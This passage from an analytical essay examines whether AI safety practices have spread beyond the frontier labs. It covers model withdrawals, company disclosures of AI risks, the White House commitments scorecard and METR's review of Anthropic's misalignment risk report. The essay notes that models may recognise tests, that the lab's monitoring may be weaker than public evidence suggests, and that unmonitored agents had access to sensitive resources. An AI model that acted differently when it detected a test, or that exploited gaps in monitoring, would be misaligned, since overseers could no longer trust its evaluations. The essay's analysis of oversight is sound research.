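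In that case, much of the loss would fall on the companies in the middle. The commercial terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right* let Anthropic suspend a service that the law prohibits it from providing, without liability for the consequences. An Indian company that had promised a British insurer an uninterrupted claims system would still have to keep that promise or pay for breaking it. The safest contract would let the company change models in an emergency, though a careful insurer would want to know how the company had tested the substitute.

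The withdrawal caused more alarm than disruption in India. On 25 June the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, recorded the American assurances and Indian fears that a sudden cut-off could paralyse public utilities and financial systems. The US government did give American organisations priority, letting a group of them return to Mythos 5 on 26 June while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its partners abroad.

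The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a different filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during routine coding. Fable 5 notifies the user of each blocked request and passes it to Opus 4.8. This was a real change in the product for Indian software companies, whose staff routinely write and correct code. Any tests from before 12 June were also out of date, because the filter had changed and a second model now answered some requests.

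### What is left after a switch

A firm that fell back on Opus 4.8 in June kept most of the safeguards it had inherited, since Anthropic still monitored its use and the same usage policy applied. Moving to another lab would have meant different filters and terms. The newest alternative might not have been available either. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. If a firm had moved to a downloaded model, the only safeguards that came with it would have been the refusals trained into the model's weights.

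The Indian IT companies have reduced the risk by working with several suppliers. TCS has partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, while Wipro has access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft. In *Anthropic pulling the plug will push Indian IT firms*, HFS Research expected the withdrawal to lead to more designs that work with any model. Such designs solve the problem of availability, but they don't by themselves preserve the safeguards, because a program can lose a filter as soon as it switches models.

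Others want India to rely on its own models. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, responded to the withdrawal by calling for less dependence on foreign technology. HCLTech, another large IT-services company, was already investing $150 million in Sarvam for a stake of about 10%. Nandan Nilekani, chairman of Infosys, however, had argued in 2024 that India should concentrate on using AI rather than build "one more LLM". A model trained in India would protect an Indian bank from an order like the one in June, if the bank also had servers to run it on. But unless the bank did its own testing, it would still rely on the safeguards that came with the model, and Sarvam has had far less time and money than Anthropic to develop them.

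Tamarind, the imaginary company in Pune with a chat assistant for small loans, illustrates how much a firm's own safeguards can matter. Its engineers have a fixed set of 200 attacks, four of which still succeed. Suppose the purchased model and its supplier's filters stop 180 of them, and Tamarind's own check stops 16 of the other 20. The supplier then withdraws the model, and the replacement stops only 120. If Tamarind's check still catches four-fifths of the rest, it stops 64, and 16 attacks succeed. For a competitor with the same two models but no check of its own, the number of successful attacks would rise from 20 to 80.

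The number of successful attacks quadruples at both companies, but Tamarind starts from a much lower number and can measure the change the same day. Tamarind may do worse than calculated, because a check written for the old model could miss harmful answers that the new one words differently. It could probably fix the check with a few Fridays' work. It could not replace Anthropic's monitoring, because Anthropic can look for the same fraudster across many customers' chatbots and Tamarind sees only its own.

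## The argument that only vocabulary has spread

Tamarind can count the attacks that get past its filters, but Tamarind is imaginary. Few real firms in Japan, Korea, India or Europe have published a number like that. A sceptic could conclude that most of them have nothing to publish, and might argue as follows:

1. Firms' public statements about AI safety are general, and nobody verifies them.
2. Firms seldom mention the severe risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, for which the labs designed their practices.
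3. If firms had really adopted the practices, outsiders would see traces of the work, such as test results, delayed launches and incident reports.
4. Outsiders find few such traces.
5. Therefore, what has spread is mainly vocabulary.

If this is right, adoption mostly stops at terms and documents, and the spread of AI safety is largely a case of decoupling.

### General statements that nobody checks

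The sceptic is mostly right that firms' statements are general. The Brookings reviewers found the Hiroshima reports general, and SaferAI gave even the best frontier safety framework only 34%. The same problem appears in a much larger group of companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the research group MIT FutureTech, found that 71 of the world's 100 largest listed companies reported at least one measure against AI risks. The researchers had planned to match each measure to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail.

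L'Oréal's code of ethics, which Saeri and colleagues quote, is one exception. It discusses a tool that recommends skin products but works less well on some skin tones, and it tells staff not to put a tool on the market if it doesn't serve all consumers. This specific rule addresses a risk the company really has, and it could stop a launch. By contrast, Nomura Research Institute in Japan wrote that AI development had "outstripped the evolution of governance frameworks". Saeri and colleagues counted this as acknowledging a risk, though it doesn't commit the company to any action.

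Outsiders can check some of what firms say. ISO auditors see some of the records behind a certificate, and the EU's AI Office can demand records from model developers. But most statements get no such check, so readers have no good way to tell whether they are true.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

The best evidence for the claim about severe risks is the main part of the same study. Saeri and colleagues took the 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025 and drew another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. People then reviewed the results. The test was easy to pass, because a company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant and didn't have to describe a response.

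Many companies failed it. Of the 100 largest, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus eight percentage points. The table shows five of the risks. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or self-copying that could enable mass harm. "Misalignment" means that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users.

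| Risk acknowledged | 100 largest companies | Top 1,000 (estimate) | General-purpose AI developers among the 100 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 85% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% | 62% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% | 46% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 31% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0.2% | 15% |

The last column covers only thirteen companies, so 15% means two of them, Google's parent Alphabet and IBM. Eleven acknowledged discrimination. These figures count against the view that developers' public documents reflect the labs' priorities.

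The higher figure for weapons and cyberattacks is misleading because it includes PepsiCo, which warned investors that criminals could use AI to write malware. PepsiCo was worried about becoming a victim, whereas the labs' policies are about what their own models could do. The figure for dangerous capabilities is probably too low. NVIDIA has published a frontier safety framework, yet the study does not count it among the companies that acknowledged dangerous capabilities. One reason may be that the study puts help with weapons and cyberattacks, the main subject of most frameworks, in a different category.

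Saeri and colleagues do not break down the acknowledgements by region. They report only where the companies are based, with 89 of the 200 in the United States, 26 in China, 11 in Japan, 8 in India, 6 in Germany, and 5 each in France and Britain. Of the thirteen general-purpose developers on their list, only Samsung is based in Japan, Korea, India or the European Union, and it acknowledged neither misalignment nor dangerous capabilities.

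The study's list also includes few of the firms most active in AI safety in these countries. NTT, Fujitsu and Naver are missing. The eight Indian companies include two steelmakers and a supermarket chain, but not Infosys or TCS. Apart from seven documents in Chinese, the researchers worked with English texts, so they would have missed a policy that a company published only in Japanese or Korean.

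OpenAI and Anthropic are absent too, because neither was publicly traded when Saeri and colleagues drew the sample. The researchers also left out model cards, where developers often report their tests for dangerous abilities. They measured what companies wrote, so a company that didn't mention severe risks may still be working to reduce them. The study supports the sceptic's claim that large companies seldom mention these risks, but it is weak evidence of what they do about them.

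### Whether the labs had anything to pass on

The sceptic assumes that the labs themselves have working practices. If the labs had only vocabulary, nothing else could have spread from them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company red-teams its models internally. A company got a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence for a yes. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

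The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Stability AI in London scored 37%, the same as at least three American companies, so these results give little reason to think that location matters.

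Some of the points were too easy to get. Half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and so met the commitment on labelling such content without doing anything. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and no score above two-thirds.)

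The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, so a company that scored zero may have been careless or may just not have disclosed what it did. Wang and colleagues also had no scores from before the commitments, so they could not tell whether signing changed anything. Still, the leading labs had published evidence for about three-quarters of what they had promised, so they had adopted more than the vocabulary.

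The evidence about Anthropic is more detailed. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out eight claims to support its conclusion that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It also describes how the company monitors its own use of its models and lists weaknesses in the argument, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In October, three METR researchers assessed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed on balance that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk. After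 seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic has clearly reached the operation level on the five-level scale, but its safeguards' effect on catastrophic risk is unproven. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, a developer in Seoul could copy every one of those safeguards and still be in danger once its models became more capable.

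Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a more basic criticism of the labs' voluntary commitments, rating their accountability as "failing" because the labs decide what counts as safe, test themselves and interpret the results. Rost also credits the labs with investing more in safety than any law required. The criticism is partly out of date, because the EU has since gained the power to fine developers, and METR's reviews provide some outside scrutiny. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. But Anthropic chose to invite METR, and labs can usually replace a reviewer they dislike.

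The August report also contains admissions that a company could not make if it had adopted only the vocabulary of safety. The blogger thezvi lists several in *Anthropic Risk Report* and credits Anthropic with disclosing much that it did not have to. In one case, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, a gap that a company can report only if it already monitors its agents.

### When silence counts as evidence

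The weakest part of the sceptic's argument is the claim that real practice would leave visible traces. Anthropic publishes more than most companies, but outsiders still see only a fraction of the evidence. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

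The less often firms with a working practice publish evidence of it, the less a reader can infer from a firm's silence. Suppose that 50 of 100 software companies in Osaka red-team their products. If 10 of those 50 publish something about it, 90 companies are silent, and 40 of them red-team. A silent company then has a 44% chance of red-teaming, only slightly below the 50% for all the companies. If 45 of the 50 publish, only 5 of the 55 silent companies red-team, and the chance falls to 9%.

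The sceptic has to assume that a company that publishes nothing about a practice doesn't have it, which is realistic only for practices that must be public to work. A reward for outsiders who find flaws is useless if nobody has heard of it. Eight of the sixteen companies in the White House study scored zero for such rewards, and most of those eight probably had no suitable programme. Security is different, because a company has good reasons not to describe it. Only Anthropic published evidence of a programme against insider threats, but it is hard to believe that Microsoft, which sells security software to other companies, had none.

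Most of the practices that matter to an ordinary firm resemble security work. A bank in Mumbai gains little by publishing the attacks that worked on its chatbot, and publishing them might help the next attacker.

The sceptic is right that outsiders find little evidence that safety practice has spread, but there is some, such as Naver's checks on its services and Sarvam's training against successful attacks. Neither company has described delaying or cancelling a launch because of a failed test. A company might not want its customers to know why it delayed a launch, so the lack of such accounts is a reason for doubt but does not prove that the tests never change anything.

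### Firms with no frontier model to test

Most firms have no reason to mention biological weapons, because they don't have a model that could help anyone make one. Saeri and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. The four large companies that acknowledged dangerous capabilities all develop general-purpose models. Of the 21 banks, insurers and other financial companies among the 100 largest, 11 acknowledged fraud, 10 discrimination and none misalignment, which is roughly how a bank's customers would want it to rank those risks.

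Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts thought their sector was vulnerable to it. The likelihood rose by 7.4 percentage points with each additional point on a five-point scale of vulnerability.

But the sceptic can make the same complaint about risks more ordinary than biological weapons. Ten of the 21 financial companies did not mention AI-enabled fraud. Companies failed to acknowledge a risk in 77% of the cases where experts judged their sector extremely vulnerable to it. Of the 96 large companies that use AI in their products or operations, only IBM acknowledged the risks that arise when AI agents interact with each other. Experts gave such companies a primary responsibility for those risks, which a firm can face without a frontier model, for example if it lets two purchased agents negotiate a contract.

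This reply also does not help a company that trains general-purpose models. Samsung and Naver may be far enough behind the frontier to skip some tests for now, but they should be able to say which result would make them start running them.

### Whether deeds follow words

A firm might also adopt the words first and the practice later. Once a company has published a policy, employees can cite it when they ask for a budget, and customers can ask for proof that the company follows it. Some Japanese companies that answered the Hiroshima questionnaire said it had helped them work out who was responsible for what, so answering it had at least a small effect.

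Better evidence comes from climate policy. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and others, which examined a British rule requiring listed companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Nobody had ordered them to emit less, so disclosure alone apparently led to the cuts.

However, British companies were legally required to publish a figure, which investors could compare with last year's and with a competitor's. An AI policy is usually voluntary and contains no such figure, and chatbot safety has no unit equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Saeri and colleagues describe climate reporting as moving from voluntary disclosure through a common framework to mandates. But the British rule dates from 2013, four years before the international recommendations they treat as the common framework,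 so it does not show voluntary statements gradually leading to action. It better supports requiring firms to report their test results.

The record of voluntary promises in AI seems less encouraging. Many pledges to fill in the Hiroshima form remain unkept, and Mistral's Seoul framework is overdue. Saeri and colleagues also cite research on environmental reporting which found that some companies disclose selectively instead of changing what they do.

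Most of these policies are less than three years old, so it is too early to rule out that they will change what firms do. A researcher could match firms that published an AI policy in 2024 with similar firms that did not, and ask both groups in 2027 when a test last led them to change a release. If publishing a policy leads to changes in practice, the first group should give more recent and more specific answers.

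### What is left of the argument

The sceptic is largely right that firms' statements about AI safety are mostly general and unverified, and that there is little public evidence of working practice. Large listed companies also seldom mention the most severe risks, but this is a serious criticism only of those that develop powerful models. The conclusion that only vocabulary has spread depends on the claim that real practice would leave visible traces, and that claim is false for much of the important work.

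The remaining claims support a weaker conclusion, that safety vocabulary and written policies have spread much further than public evidence of practice. For most firms in Japan, Korea, India and Europe, it is therefore unknown whether they apply these policies in their operations. The sceptic can still refuse to credit a firm for work it won't show to anyone, even an auditor or a customer under a confidentiality agreement.
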